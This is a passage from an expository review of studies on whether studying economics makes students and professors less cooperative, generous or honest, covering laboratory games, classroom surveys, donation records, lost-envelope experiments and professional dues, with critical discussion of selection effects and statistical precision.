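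In *Are People Trained in Economics "Different," and if so, Why?*, Hellmich (2019) reviewed surveys, experiments and field studies and concluded that people trained in economics seem to behave differently in certain situations, but that most of the evidence is ambiguous. This seems right for the laboratory evidence, since the difference between economics students and others is much less consistent among women and nearly disappears when players can make promises.

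### Comparing students in different years

Frank and colleagues looked for a training effect by comparing students who were at different stages of their degrees at a single point in time. In the versions without promises, defection among students of other subjects was 13.5 points lower in the last two years of college than in the first two, but among economics majors it was only 3.7 points lower. The gap between the groups was about 10 points wider in the later years, which they consider consistent with a training effect.

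But two thirds of the later gap already existed among the younger students. Some of them had taken up to two years of economics, so this doesn't isolate the effect of selection, but it leaves less of the gap for further training to explain.

The 10-point change is also well within the range of chance. Frank and colleagues do not give the number of students in each of the four groups. But even if all 267 subjects had played without promises and were divided evenly among the groups, the standard error of the change would be about 10 points, since most people made the same choice in both games. The real figure must be higher, because some subjects played the version with promises.

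Even a precise estimate would have a second problem, because the older and younger students are different people. Suppose that 74 of 100 young economics majors would defect, and that they become more cooperative at the same rate as other students, so that two years later only 60 would. If 14 of the 40 cooperators have switched to another subject by then, 60 of the remaining 86 economics majors defect. That is 70 percent, the same as in the experiment, even though economics courses have had no effect on anyone. This is a lot of switching, but less switching combined with some sampling error in the same direction would produce the same result.

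Other studies that compare year groups have mixed results. Etzioni notes that older and younger economics students were equally corruptible in the bribery experiment. Two German-language studies got different results from similar questions about whether it is fair to raise the price of bottled water on a hot day. As Kirchgaessner recounts, Bruno Frey, Werner Pommerehne and Beat Gygi (1993) found only slight differences between beginners and advanced economics students at universities in Zurich and the Saarland. Justus Haucap and Tobias Just (2004) found that 40 percent of first-year economics students at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg considered the price system fair, compared with 60 percent of advanced students.

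The students in the Hamburg sample were all men who would serve as officers for at least twelve years. They had similar career prospects, so differences in sex or expected income could hardly explain the result. But they were unlike most economics students, and the question was about attitudes to markets, not cooperation. Courses may well change what students think about prices without making them more likely to defect.

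### Is it just the textbook answer?

The objection that economics students simply give the textbook answer doesn't fit the results very well. In the 1993 version with promises, the textbook answer was still to defect, but economics majors cooperated in more than 70 percent of their choices. When Marwell and Ames questioned their 32 graduate students after the experiment, only two could name the theory it tested. The students were not simply reciting a lesson about free-riding, though they may still have noticed that keeping the tokens paid more.

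Differences also appear in situations without a familiar answer. Few courses cover decisions like the one in the bribery experiment, where students could choose a plumber in return for a bribe, and Gerlach's three-player game was probably new to everyone who played it. Games with two equilibria, like the one Cadsby and Maynes used, have no single correct choice in theory.

Yezer and colleagues make a version of the objection that is harder to dismiss. They argue that games, like surveys, measure candour as well as behaviour, so economics students might only be less embarrassed about choosing the selfish option. The payment method in the 1993 experiment hid each player's choices from their partners, but the experimenters could still read the forms. If embarrassment explains the difference, promises might close the gap between economics students and others because economics students are also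 embarrassed to break a promise.

Laboratory games cannot settle whether the difference carries over to ordinary life, because the players know they are in a study. Kirchgaessner thinks it reasonable to expect similar differences after students graduate, but he warns that people in these experiments are playing and not really acting. The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Economics professors were more likely than other professors to tell Frank and colleagues that they gave nothing to charity. But when Yezer and colleagues left apparently lost envelopes for students to find, students in economics classes returned more of them than students in other classes did.

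## Studies that follow students through their courses

Researchers can avoid the problems of comparing different year groups by questioning the same students before and after a course. Answers can still change for reasons unrelated to the teaching, so most of these studies also follow a class in another subject. Researchers then estimate the effect of training by subtracting the change in the comparison class from the change in the economics class, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

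Suppose cooperation falls from 50 to 44 percent in an economics class and from 60 to 58 percent in an astronomy class. The first class fell by 6 points and the second by 2, so the estimated effect of the economics course is a fall of 4 points. The 10-point gap at the start drops out of the calculation. Girardi and colleagues write the method as an equation:

outcome = *α* + *γ* × (second survey) + *β* × (second survey and economics class) + error

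Here *α* is each student's starting level, *γ* is the change in the comparison class, and *β* is the extra change in the economics class.

The method assumes that both classes would have changed by the same amount if nobody had taken economics. A question that Yezer and colleagues asked in autumn 1993 shows why a comparison class helps. They asked students in two economics classes, a biology class and a psychology class to choose between two futures. In one, the American economy would grow by 7 percent a year and Japan's by 15 percent. In the other, America's would grow by 5 percent and Japan's by 4 percent. The share who preferred the second future, in which both economies grow more slowly but America's grows faster than Japan's, fell from 61 to 56 percent over the semester.

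Answers moved the same way in all four classes, and Yezer and colleagues suspect that the public debate about the North American Free Trade Agreement was the cause. In a survey of economics students alone, the change would have looked like an effect of learning about the gains from trade. Subtracting the change in the comparison class removes such an influence only if it affects both groups equally, and economics students may well follow a trade debate more closely than biology students do.

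Dropout is another problem, even when researchers track individuals. Students who leave before the second survey can't distort the average change, but those who stay may react to the course differently from those who left. Students also choose their instructors, and those who pick a particular lecturer may be easier to persuade even if their first answers are typical. When students answer the same questionnaire twice, some will remember and repeat their first answers, which hides real change. Others may see the same game in an economics lecture between the two surveys, while the comparison class does not.

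### The Cornell honesty survey

Frank and colleagues used this design at Cornell University with two introductory microeconomics classes and an introductory astronomy class. One economics instructor, a mainstream economist whose research included game theory, heavily emphasised the prisoner's dilemma and how the need to survive often works against cooperation. The other specialised in economic development in Maoist China and spent less time on these topics, but assigned a mainstream textbook.

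Students considered two situations. In the first, a computer company ships ten computers to a small business but bills it for only nine. In the second, somebody finds a lost envelope with $100 inside and the owner's name and address on it. For each situation, students estimated the probability that another person would act honestly and the probability that they would do so themselves. They answered all four questions in the first week of the semester, in September, and again in the last week, in December. Frank and colleagues recorded whether each student's answer to each question had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

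The shift towards less honest answers was greater in the game theorist's class than in the development specialist's class, and greater there than in the astronomy class. In a longer version of the article, Frank and colleagues report that the game theorist's class tended towards more cynical answers, the development specialist's class did not, and the astronomy students became slightly less cynical. So even if the teaching caused the shift, the survey is better evidence about a course that dwells on the prisoner's dilemma than about introductory economics in general.

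The result is fragile because each kind of teaching was represented by a single class. The two economics instructors must have differed in more than their attention to the prisoner's dilemma, and any of those other differences could have affected their students. The classes were also fairly small, with 48 students in the game theorist's class, 115 in the development specialist's and 30 in astronomy. On any one question, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the share of less honest answers differed by roughly 20 percentage points between the game theorist's class and the astronomy class. Frank and colleagues reported no significance tests for the survey.

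Recording only the direction of change adds to the uncertainty, because a student who goes from 80 to 79 percent counts the same as one who goes from 80 to 20. Yezer and colleagues also point out that students who start at 0 or 100 can move in only one direction.

The answers were also hypothetical, and students seem to have overstated their own honesty. In unpublished Cornell figures that Yezer and colleagues obtained, students put their own chance of returning the $100 at 74 percent on average, but a stranger's at 35 percent. A shift towards answers that report less honest behaviour might therefore mean that students had become more candid about themselves. This objection applies less to the questions about other people, where students had no reason to protect their own image.

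Researchers also disagree about whether the two economics classes started out equally cooperative. Frank and colleagues say their average first answers were virtually the same. Yezer and colleagues, working from the unpublished averages, say the game theorist's class began considerably more cooperative on all the questions. If they are right, part of that class's decline could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high first measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones.

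### The repetition at George Washington University

In autumn 1993, Yezer and colleagues repeated the survey, with the same wording, in two introductory economics classes of about 175 students and in biology and psychology classes of about 130. Both economics instructors taught standard neoclassical material, but one deliberately stressed the advantages of cooperative solutions. The table shows the change in each class's average answer over the semester, in percentage points. A minus sign means a less cooperative answer.

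| Question | Economics A | Economics B | Biology | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the owner report the billing error? | −1.3 | −7.1 | −3.1 | +4.6 |
| Would you report it? | −2.9 | −4.0 | −3.1 | +5.7 |
| Would a stranger return your $100? | +4.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 | −2.1 |
| Would you return a stranger's $100? | −0.7 | −5.8 | −1.9 | −2.4 |

Six of the eight changes in the economics classes were in the less cooperative direction. Only two were significant even at the 10 percent level, the fall of 7.1 points and the rise of 4.3. Averaged over all four questions, answers fell by about 2 points in the economics classes and by 0.2 in the other classes, so the estimated training effect is about −1.8 points. The estimate would be close to zero if biology were the only comparison class, and about −3.4 if psychology were.

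Yezer and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of any influence from the teaching, but their data are less decisive than this suggests. A fall of 7.1 points that is significant at the 10 percent level but not the 5 percent level has a standard error of about 4 points. The true change in the class on that question could be anything from a fall of 15 points to no fall.

They also argue, mistakenly, that larger classes would not have affected the results, because the critical value of the test statistic hardly changes once a class has 125 students. But the standard error shrinks as the class grows. With four times as many students it would halve, and the same 7-point fall would be clearly significant.

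Their survey was anonymous, to encourage candour, so they could not track individuals and could compare only class averages. This makes the estimates less precise, and students who stopped attending could have shifted the averages. The repetition is a good reason to doubt that introductory economics has a large effect on such answers, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

In their reply, *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* (1996), Frank, Gilovich and Regan accepted that the classroom surveys and field experiments were ambiguous. They based their case on three other claims: that economics training encourages the view that people are mainly self-interested, that this view leads people to expect others to defect, and that people who expect defection overwhelmingly defect themselves. They argued that these claims put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who denies that the training inhibits cooperation.

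The last claim is well supported, since nearly all the Cornell students who imagined a partner certain to defect said they would defect too. The first claim is the weak one. Economics students in the prisoner's dilemma experiment were 42 percent more likely than others to predict that a partner would defect, but this doesn't show that they learned to expect defection in class. At George Washington University, economics students became less confident about business owners over the semester and slightly more confident about strangers who find money. Even a real loss of confidence would lower cooperation only among conditional cooperators.

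### Four microeconomics courses in Massachusetts

Girardi and colleagues' study is the most informative one of a single semester because they measured expectations directly and used real money. They followed students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst through four intermediate microeconomics courses and, for comparison, a large nutrition course. They chose intermediate microeconomics because it exposes undergraduates most intensively to models of self-interested agents (Girardi 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). Of 295 enrolled students, 207 completed the online survey at both the start and end of the semester. An earlier analysis used 202 students, 156 in economics and 46 in nutrition.

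Two of the four economics courses were conventional and used standard textbooks. A third, which Girardi and colleagues call "Post Walrasian", focused on strategic interaction and incomplete contracts, and included behavioural experiments and models of people who care about others. Two members of the research team, Bowles and Halliday, had written its textbook. The fourth was an online course that added social preferences to conventional material. All four had the same prerequisites and an identical description in the enrolment system, so students had little information for choosing between them by content.

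Students played a dictator game with charities as the recipients, which measured generosity. They also played a *trust game*, in which one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. The amount sent was another measure of generosity, and the amount returned was a measure of reciprocity. The researchers also measured students' expectations by paying them for correct guesses about what other people would do in both games.

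Girardi and colleagues found that, at the start of the semester, economics students had a much more favourable opinion of markets than nutrition students. The economics students were also slightly further to the right politically and slightly less generous. Over the semester, the two groups changed by similar amounts. The researchers found no discernible effect of studying economics on generosity, reciprocity or expectations of others, and the results did not depend on which economics course the students took. Studying economics also had little or no effect on views of markets and regulation or on trust in government.

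Economics students' views did shift on one statement, that immigration should be prohibited except where immigrants can be shown to improve the lives of current residents. Their support for it rose by 0.33 standard deviations relative to the nutrition students (standard error 0.13, 95 percent interval about 0.08 to 0.58), though they were still more likely to disagree with it than to agree. The researchers had tested many outcomes, and after a correction for this the p-value was 0.09, so the result could easily be chance. A view on immigration is also weak evidence about cooperation.

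The size of the effect the study could have missed depends on how precise the game measures were. If they were as precise as the immigration question, the 95 percent interval would extend about a quarter of a standard deviation on either side of each estimate. But choices in games probably vary more from one occasion to the next than answers to that question do. With 156 students in one group and 46 in the other, and a correlation of 0.5 between a student's first and second choices, the interval would extend about a third of a standard deviation each way.

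For a yes-or-no choice on which people split evenly, these distances correspond to about 13 and 17 percentage points. The adjusted gap in the 1993 prisoner's dilemma experiment was almost 17 points. An estimate of zero would therefore make it unlikely that a single semester could produce a gap that large, but an effect of 5 or 10 points would be hard to distinguish from no effect. The comparison is rough because giving to charity is not the same as cooperating in a dilemma. Estimates for the separate courses are even less precise, so the lack of a difference between them is weak evidence that course content doesn't matter.

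Small effects could still add up over a degree. If each of six courses lowered generosity by a tenth of a standard deviation and the effects lasted, the total would be six tenths, but a study this size would usually fail to detect the effect of any one course. Girardi and colleagues acknowledge that one semester may be too short. They also consider that the main effect might come from introductory economics, in which case part of the lower generosity at the start would be due to earlier teaching rather than selection. But they cite another study that found a larger effect at the intermediate level than at the introductory level.

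Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) found more self-interested choices straight after a brief exposure to economic ideas, but Girardi and colleagues suggest that such shifts might be temporary. Alternatively, students may absorb the self-interest model, but lessons about trust and mutual benefit in markets may offset its effect.

The blog post *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2023) questions whether the results apply elsewhere. Economists know the Amherst department as heterodox, meaning outside the mainstream. It may attract students who are unlikely to be swayed by talk of utility maximisation, and its lecturers may teach even a standard textbook in an unusual way. This is a fair reason to repeat the study in other departments, but it does not explain why the economics students at Amherst already had a much more favourable view of markets than the nutrition students did.

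### Introductory economics and game theory

None of the classes at Cornell, George Washington or Amherst was a dedicated game theory course. Such a course spends weeks on strategic choice, while an introductory course may spend an hour on the prisoner's dilemma. The closest were the Cornell class that stressed the prisoner's dilemma, where students' answers became more cynical, and the Post Walrasian course at Amherst, where behaviour did not change.

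These results needn't conflict, because the two courses taught different lessons about strategy. The Cornell instructor emphasised pressures against cooperation, while the Amherst students also studied experiments and models in which people care about others. But the studies also used different measures, and the Cornell result may be due to chance, so the contrast shouldn't be attributed to the syllabus alone. A better test would have the same instructor teach both versions of the course to several classes, then have the students play one-shot and repeated games.

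### Whole degrees in economics and business

Studies of whole degrees allow more time for an effect to build up, but many cover degrees that combine economics with business. The largest recent one, Sundemo and Löfgren's *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?* (2025), followed more than 900 students from three successive cohorts of a bachelor's programme in business and economics. These students became less prosocial over time relative to a control group of comparable students, and younger students changed significantly more.

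An earlier version of the study, *Isolating Nature from Nurture* (2022), adds that students in other disciplines showed no such decline. In this study the business and economics students changed, unlike the economics majors in Frank and colleagues' comparison of year groups.

Their result and the null result from Amherst may both be right. A degree lasts much longer than a semester, and a sample of this size can reveal smaller changes. The two studies also measured different things. Sundemo and Löfgren tracked values, and to support this measure they show that students with more prosocial attitudes gave more in a dictator game with real donations to charity. That correlation doesn't show that a student whose values shift during a degree will give less as a result.

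The effects also differed among students who specialised in accounting, finance, economics and other subjects, so the average for the programme does not estimate the effect of economics. Researchers at a Belgian business school could separate the subjects more clearly, because the school offers business and economics as two degrees with the same fees and structure. They surveyed students in their first week and at the end of their first year. Some of the business students' beliefs and values changed, but those of the economics students did not, although their degree contained more economics. If economic theory had caused the change, the economics students should have changed too. But one year is a short time, and several questions were about markets and large firms, which have little to do with cooperation.

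Classmates may matter as much as the curriculum. In *Economics education and value change*, Racko, Strauss and Burchell (2017) followed 197 economics students for two years across three programmes, one dominated by a single outlook and two with more varied outlooks. They measured how much students valued power, pleasure and independence, and found larger changes in the more uniform programme. They argue that students adopt the values of economics largely by mixing with others who share them. The programmes also differed in language and teaching methods, which could explain some of the difference. If they are right, part of the training effect comes from classmates, and teaching the same theory to a class with more varied views might have much less influence.

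*Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) points to a training effect in business, although it compared students at different stages of their degrees and didn't follow individuals. It analysed a 2010 experiment in which 218 students in Berlin played six versions of the dictator game with real money. They were in the first or final terms of degrees in business administration or social work. On average, first-term business students gave away 39 percent of the money and first-term social work students 46 percent. Final-term business students gave less than first-term business students, while social work students gave about the same amount at both stages.

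Petersen and colleagues also looked at the most selfish choice, leaving the other player nothing. Final-term business students were 8 to 16 percentage points more likely to choose it than first-term social work students, depending on the game. First-term business students fell in between, and Petersen and colleagues attribute roughly half of the difference to selection and half to training.

That division assumes that the final-term students had started out like the first-term ones. Petersen and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the two groups of business students did not differ significantly in broad values, as they might have if the more generous students had dropped out. But a survey with about 55 students in each group could easily have missed a moderate difference. Social work is also an unusual comparison, for the same reason that nursing was in an earlier experiment.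 The apparent change among business students doesn't depend on that comparison, but their degree was in business administration, which the article describes as economics training.

Studies that deal with selection more directly suggest a small effect or none. Petersen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, who used cut-offs in the Chinese university admission system. Students just above and just below a cut-off should be very similar apart from the subject they end up studying. Chen and colleagues found no difference between economics students and others in trust, dictator or ultimatum games. Frey and Meier (2003) likewise found no decline in student donations in Zurich that they could attribute to studying economics.

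## Donations, lost envelopes and other behaviour outside the laboratory

Around 2000, students at the University of Zurich had to decide every semester whether to give money to one or both of two funds. The letter for renewing their registration had a box for each fund. Ticking one added 7 Swiss francs (about $4.20) to the compulsory fee to fund cheap loans for needy students, and ticking the other added 5 francs (about $3) to support foreigners studying at the university. Frey and Meier analysed five semesters of records, which cover 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students.

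The students were spending their own money and had no reason to see a registration form as a game with a textbook answer. Students of economics and business gave to at least one fund in 61.8 percent of their decisions, compared with 68.7 percent for students of other subjects. The gap varied a lot with the stage of study. Economics and business students at Zurich spend about two years together on the basics of micro- and macroeconomics. Those who pass an exam then choose either business or economics proper, which Frey and Meier call political economics. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which students gave to at least one fund.

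| | Economics and business | Other subjects | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First semester | 68.0 | 72.8 | 4.7 |
| Basic stage (including first semester) | 67.2 | 71.1 | 3.9 |
| Main stage | 56.1 | 69.9 | 13.9 |
| Doctorate | 61.3 | 60.6 | −0.7 |

Much of the gap existed before students began their university courses. New students made their first decision before their first lecture, and those entering economics already gave less. A gap of about 3.6 points remained after Frey and Meier adjusted for age, sex, nationality and whether students had studied economics at school. The gap also disappears among doctoral students, who have studied the most economics. Comparing only the basic and main stages would therefore suggest a larger training effect than the full evidence supports.

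Most of the difference at entry came from future business students. Among students whose later subject is recorded, 61 percent of future business students gave during the basic stage, compared with 73 percent of future economists. Both groups were taking the same courses at the time, so the courses alone can't explain the difference. The future economists, who went on to study the most economic theory, started out about as generous as students of other subjects.

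### Did the same students give less over time?

The jump in the gap at the main stage could still be a training effect, or the exam could be filtering out the more generous students. Frey and Meier separated these explanations with a *fixed-effects* model, which compares each student only with the same student at other times:

log-odds of giving = student's own level + *β* × (semesters of economics) + other influences

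The odds are the probability of giving divided by the probability of not giving, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50 percent chance of giving has log-odds of zero. The student's own level accounts for everything about them that stays constant, including whatever led them to choose economics.

Only students who changed their choice at least once can help to estimate *β*, which left 7,129 students and 29,874 decisions. If a student gave every time, a very high personal level explains the record equally well whatever *β* is. If a student gave once and refused once, the order affects the estimate. A negative *β* means that economics students tended more than other students to give first and refuse later.

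The estimate was −0.023 per semester of economics, with a z-value of −0.78, which implies a standard error of about 0.03 and a 95 percent interval from about −0.08 to +0.04. If the effects add up over eight semesters, the interval is −0.65 to +0.28. A student who began with a 50 percent chance of giving could then end with a chance anywhere from 34 to 57 percent.

The average effect on all students would be smaller, because most of them had firm habits. A 95 percent chance of giving would fall only to about 91 percent at the lower limit. Only a quarter of the students changed their choice during the study. If a 16-point fall applied only to them, average giving would drop by 4 points. A quarter is probably an underestimate of the share who could change, since many students made only two or three decisions in the period. But even 4 points is more than half of the overall gap between economics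 students and others. Frey and Meier conclude that economics education does not make people act more selfishly. Their estimate provides no evidence that it does, but is still consistent with an effect large enough to matter.

They also tested whether students changed on entering the main stage. The estimate was +0.12 for economics and business students together (interval about −0.33 to +0.56) and +0.86 for economists alone (−0.16 to +1.89), which makes a large fall among economists unlikely. The apparent drop among business students also disappeared, so it probably reflected who reached the main stage. However, this test can't detect an effect of the first two years, when students learned the basic theory.

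One result from the early semesters fits the selection explanation less well. In the fixed-effects model, students of other subjects became more likely to give after their first decision, by 0.42 in log-odds, while economics students hardly changed. The difference between the groups is statistically significant. Frey and Meier take the lack of change among economics students as evidence that the teaching had no effect. In a difference-in-differences comparison, however, economics students fell behind the others, as they would if training had held back a rise in their giving.

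There are two reasons to treat this result with caution. New students decide whether to give before they have met each other, and Frey and Meier suggest that people may give more once they feel closer to one another. Economics students could have missed that rise for social reasons rather than because of theory. Also, in the raw averages for all students, the gap between economics students and others narrowed rather than widened over the first three years.

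The choice of comparison group matters here as well. Economics and business students gave about as often as law students, and veterinary students gave less often than any of them. Compared with arts students, veterinary students' giving was 8 points lower after they entered the main stage, slightly more than the 7.5 points for business students. Veterinary courses don't teach the self-interest model, so it is unlikely to explain the veterinary students' lower giving.

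### Donations at the University of Washington

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used similar records from the University of Washington and reached a more mixed conclusion. Students registering for classes online could give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now (ATN), which lobbied on tuition fees and financial aid. The records covered 8,743 students and showed when each took economics classes, according to *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*, a page on Bauman's website, Stand-Up Economist.

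In a given quarter, about 5 percent of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, compared with 8 percent of other arts and sciences majors. For ATN, the figures were 10 percent and almost 15 percent, as quoted in Overcoming Bias' *On School's Function*. Bauman and Rose found no training effect among economics majors, so they attribute the majors' low rate of giving to selection. But students from other subjects became less likely to give after taking economics.

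The size of this effect is unclear. Guptara (2011), a secondhand account, reports a reduction of 2 percent for an introductory microeconomics course and 3.7 to 7.9 percent for an intermediate one. If these are percentage points, an intermediate course could have cut giving to ATN by half. If they are proportions of the original rate, even the largest reduction is about one percentage point.

The results don't contradict those from Zurich. Both studies found that economics students were already less generous when they started, and neither found a clear training effect among them. Frey and Meier did not test the effect of economics courses on students in other subjects. Their closest result is that students from high schools with an economics focus were 3.9 points less likely to give, which could reflect either selection or training. The Zurich estimates also don't rule out an effect like the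 one Bauman and Rose found. A fall from 15 to 13 percent is a change of −0.17 in log-odds, well inside the Zurich range for eight semesters.

Bauman suggests that economics affects only non-majors because they suffer a "loss of innocence", whereas majors may have changed little because they arrived with a more self-interested outlook. Economics may also affect majors, but so few of them gave that a further decline would be hard to detect. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the two groups differ.

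Bauman argues that comparing students before and after their economics classes removes the influence of sex, race and income. This works for traits that stay constant, but not for changes that happen at about the same time as the course. A student who decides in her second year to go into business might enrol in economics and stop supporting an activist group, even if the lectures have no influence on her.

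### What a refusal to donate means

Bauman's *The Dismal Education* (2011) presented the study to New York Times readers and started an argument about whether refusing to give to these groups was selfish. The economist Steven Landsburg objected in *Alas, Poor Yoram* (The Big Questions, 2011) that a student might refuse to support a campaign for lower tuition fees out of concern for the taxpayers who would have to pay instead. David Henderson, writing for Econlib (2011), agreed that the nature of the two groups matters. He also accused Bauman and Rose of wrongly inferring that people who don't give are selfish from the premise that selfish people don't give.

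Bauman first replied that a purely self-interested student would free-ride whatever the groups were worth, which is true but doesn't answer Henderson. In Stand-Up Economist's *Are economists selfish?*, Bauman accepts that the study doesn't prove that economics students are more selfish, but argues that earlier research makes the other explanation implausible. In the journal article, Bauman and Rose are more cautious about WashPIRG, writing that economics might reduce donations to some groups by making students better educated, not more selfish.

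The objection applies most strongly to the training effect, because economics courses are meant to change what students think about policies such as price controls and subsidies. Allgood, Bosshardt and colleagues found that graduates who had studied more economics usually reported views on public policy closer to those of American economists. A student whose opinion of a lobby group changes for this reason may stop donating to it without caring less about other people.

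Dislike of left-wing activism probably isn't the whole reason economics majors were less likely than others to give. If it were, the gap should be much wider for WashPIRG than for ATN, but the two gaps are proportionally similar. Economics majors were about three eighths less likely to give to WashPIRG and one third less likely to give to ATN. They may still have objected to both groups.

Opinions of the funds were linked to giving in Zurich too, where the money went to loans and support for students and not to lobbying. In Frey and Meier's online survey, economics students were more critical of the funds and further to the right politically, and both attitudes were associated with less giving. Once Frey and Meier adjusted for these attitudes and for income, economics students were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to say that they gave. But only 18 percent of students responded,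 and even before the adjustment, the economics students who did were no less likely than the others to report giving. The survey therefore can't show how much of the gap in the actual donation records comes from opinions of the funds.

Even a donation to a cause everybody supports is an imperfect measure of cooperation. Students who give to a loan fund they will never use get nothing back, so the choice resembles a dictator game more than a social dilemma. ATN is closer to a public good, because students who did not pay would also benefit from lower fees.

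The sums are also so small that habit, or the wording of the request, could easily determine whether a student gives. About two thirds of Zurich students gave, compared with fewer than one in six at Washington, a much bigger difference than any between economics students and others. At both universities women gave slightly less often than comparable men, although in the 1993 prisoner's dilemma experiment men were far more likely to defect. Whether students donate may therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat a partner.

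### Professors' reports of their own giving

For their 1993 article, Frank and colleagues mailed a questionnaire about charitable giving to 1,245 professors in 23 disciplines and received 576 usable replies, 75 of them from economists. Among the economists, 9.3 percent reported giving nothing to charity. The figure was 1.1 percent in professional schools such as education and nursing, and between 2.9 and 4.2 percent in the other five groups of disciplines.

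This difference between economists and other professors amounts to only four or five people. Seven economists gave nothing. The other groups' percentages imply a rate of about 3 percent among the remaining 501 professors, and at that rate two or three economists would have given nothing. Sex is unlikely to explain the difference, because the natural sciences are also mostly male and their share of non-givers was only a third as large.

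Average giving differed less. Frank and colleagues estimated each professor's income from years of experience and from salaries at one large private university, then predicted how much a person with that income would give. Economists gave 91 percent of the predicted amount. Their typical gift was slightly larger than that of the whole sample, but so were their salaries. They also reported slightly more volunteer work than average and voted almost as often as their colleagues. The survey suggests that a few economists give nothing, but it is much weaker evidence that economists in general are ungenerous.

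This evidence relies on what the professors said about themselves. More than half of those who received the questionnaire sent no usable reply, and people who give nothing may be less inclined to answer questions about charity. If economists who give nothing were less embarrassed to reply, or to admit the truth, they would look less generous than colleagues in other fields who gave just as little. In Zurich, where the true rate is known, 73 percent of survey respondents said they gave, but only 68 percent of all students did. Frey and Meier could not tell whether some respondents had lied or whether generous students were more likely to respond.

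### Lost envelopes

Yezer and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on what people said. In 1993 and 1994, they left envelopes in 64 classrooms at George Washington University shortly before advanced undergraduate classes began. Half the classes were in economics and half in other subjects, mostly psychology, political science and history. Each envelope was unsealed, stamped and addressed, and contained ten $1 bills and a note thanking the addressee for an informal loan. They used $1 bills so that a finder could return part of the money, and gave each envelope a different addressee so that they could trace it to a classroom.

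Students returned 18 of the 32 envelopes from economics classes (56 percent) and 10 of the 32 from other classes (31 percent). Two economics students added notes describing their efforts to find the owner. One envelope from a non-economics class came back empty, with a return address for a "Mr. IOU" in Bankruptcy City, Mississippi.

Sixty-four envelopes are too few to support Yezer and colleagues' conclusion that economics students are substantially more cooperative in real life. The difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, and an approximate 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 49 points. If three fewer envelopes had come back from economics classes and three more from the others, the return rates would have been 47 percent for economics and 41 percent for the others. The experiment is still good evidence that economics students are not much less honest with found money.

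Frey and Meier add that nobody knows who picked up the envelopes, so researchers couldn't adjust for age or sex. Some finders in economics classes may have been studying another subject. If an economics class left the envelope behind, someone in the next class, probably in a different subject, could have found it. Such mix-ups would normally make the two return rates more alike, so they don't explain the gap. Yezer and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the courses from differences between the students who chose them. Advanced economics might simply attract more conscientious students.

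Yezer and colleagues also use their honesty survey to suggest that economics students describe themselves more truthfully than other students. Students in the survey put their own chance of returning a lost $100 at 68 percent on average, with little difference between economics and other classes, but economics students returned 56 percent of the real envelopes and others 31 percent. However, the survey took place in introductory classes and asked about ten times as much money as the envelopes held.

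The amount of money may affect whether people return it. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at institutions in 40 countries. In nearly all the countries, recipients were more likely to contact the owner if the wallet held more money. If students behave the same way, they return $100 more often than $10, and the gap between their words and actions is smaller than it looks.

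In their 1996 reply, Frank and colleagues relied on the claim that economics teaches people to expect defection. The lost-envelope experiment can't test whether such expectations reduce cooperation, because someone who finds money doesn't need to predict what others will do. Returning money isn't a social dilemma either, since the owner gains roughly what the finder gives up. The experiment measures honesty, and an economics course could leave students just as honest while making them more likely to defect because they expect others to.

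### Dues to professional associations

Underpaying a membership fee is closer to free-riding, because the member still receives the benefits that others pay for. The American associations of economists, political scientists and sociologists charged higher dues to members with higher incomes, but relied on members to report their income truthfully. *Are Economists More Selfish Than Other 'Social' Scientists?* (Laband and Beil, 1999) compared the dues that members of each association paid with the incomes they reported in a separate survey.

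Beil and Laband's earlier study of political scientists, *The American Political Science Association Dues Structure*, shows how the method works. They sent questionnaires to 500 members and received 297 usable replies. Of the respondents, 2 percent reported an income below $30,000, but 25 percent of members paid the dues for that bracket. The association collected an average of $96.05 per member. If members had paid according to the incomes in the survey, the association would have collected $105.15 per member, so it lost about 9 percent.

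In *Are Economists Selfish?*, erasmuse (2004) reports from the 1999 article that the economists' association lost a smaller share of its dues to underpayment (7 percent) than the political scientists' (9 percent) or the sociologists' (22 percent). Among members earning more than $50,000, however, a larger share of economists underpaid (33 percent) than of political scientists (26 percent), though sociologists had the highest share (50 percent).

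Laband and Beil conclude that economists are significantly more honest than the other two professions. But the associations had different scales of dues, so cheating saved more money in some than in others. Frey and Meier write that Laband and Beil believed the differences were no longer significant once they accounted for this. Some apparent cheating may also be innocent because, as Beil and Laband point out, professors might pay dues according to their academic salary but report their total income in a survey.

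This evidence is still useful because it concerns trained economists who could free-ride with real money at stake and little risk of being caught. They apparently did so no more than political scientists, and probably less than sociologists. But membership is voluntary, so an economist who objected to paying could have stayed out of the association, and neither study counted those who did.

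## Experiments that assign economic ideas at random

When students choose their own courses, researchers can only estimate how those students would have behaved without them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who reads about the self-interest model. The readers and non-readers then differ beforehand only by chance, which statistical tests account for. Researchers no longer have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

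Because nobody assigns degrees at random, most of these experiments replace the course with a few minutes of reading or listening and measure behaviour immediately afterwards. They can show that an idea changes choices, but usually not whether the change lasts a week.

### A short text on self-interest

Ifcher and Zarghamee, in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, had 276 students at Santa Clara University play four games for money, read a short text, and play the games again. In the ultimatum and dictator games, students divided $20. The prisoner's dilemma paid each player $10 if both cooperated and $5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $20 and the cooperator got $0. In the public goods game, four players had $20 each, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5 and split equally, so a contributor got back 37.5 cents of each dollar. Students learned no results until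 the end.

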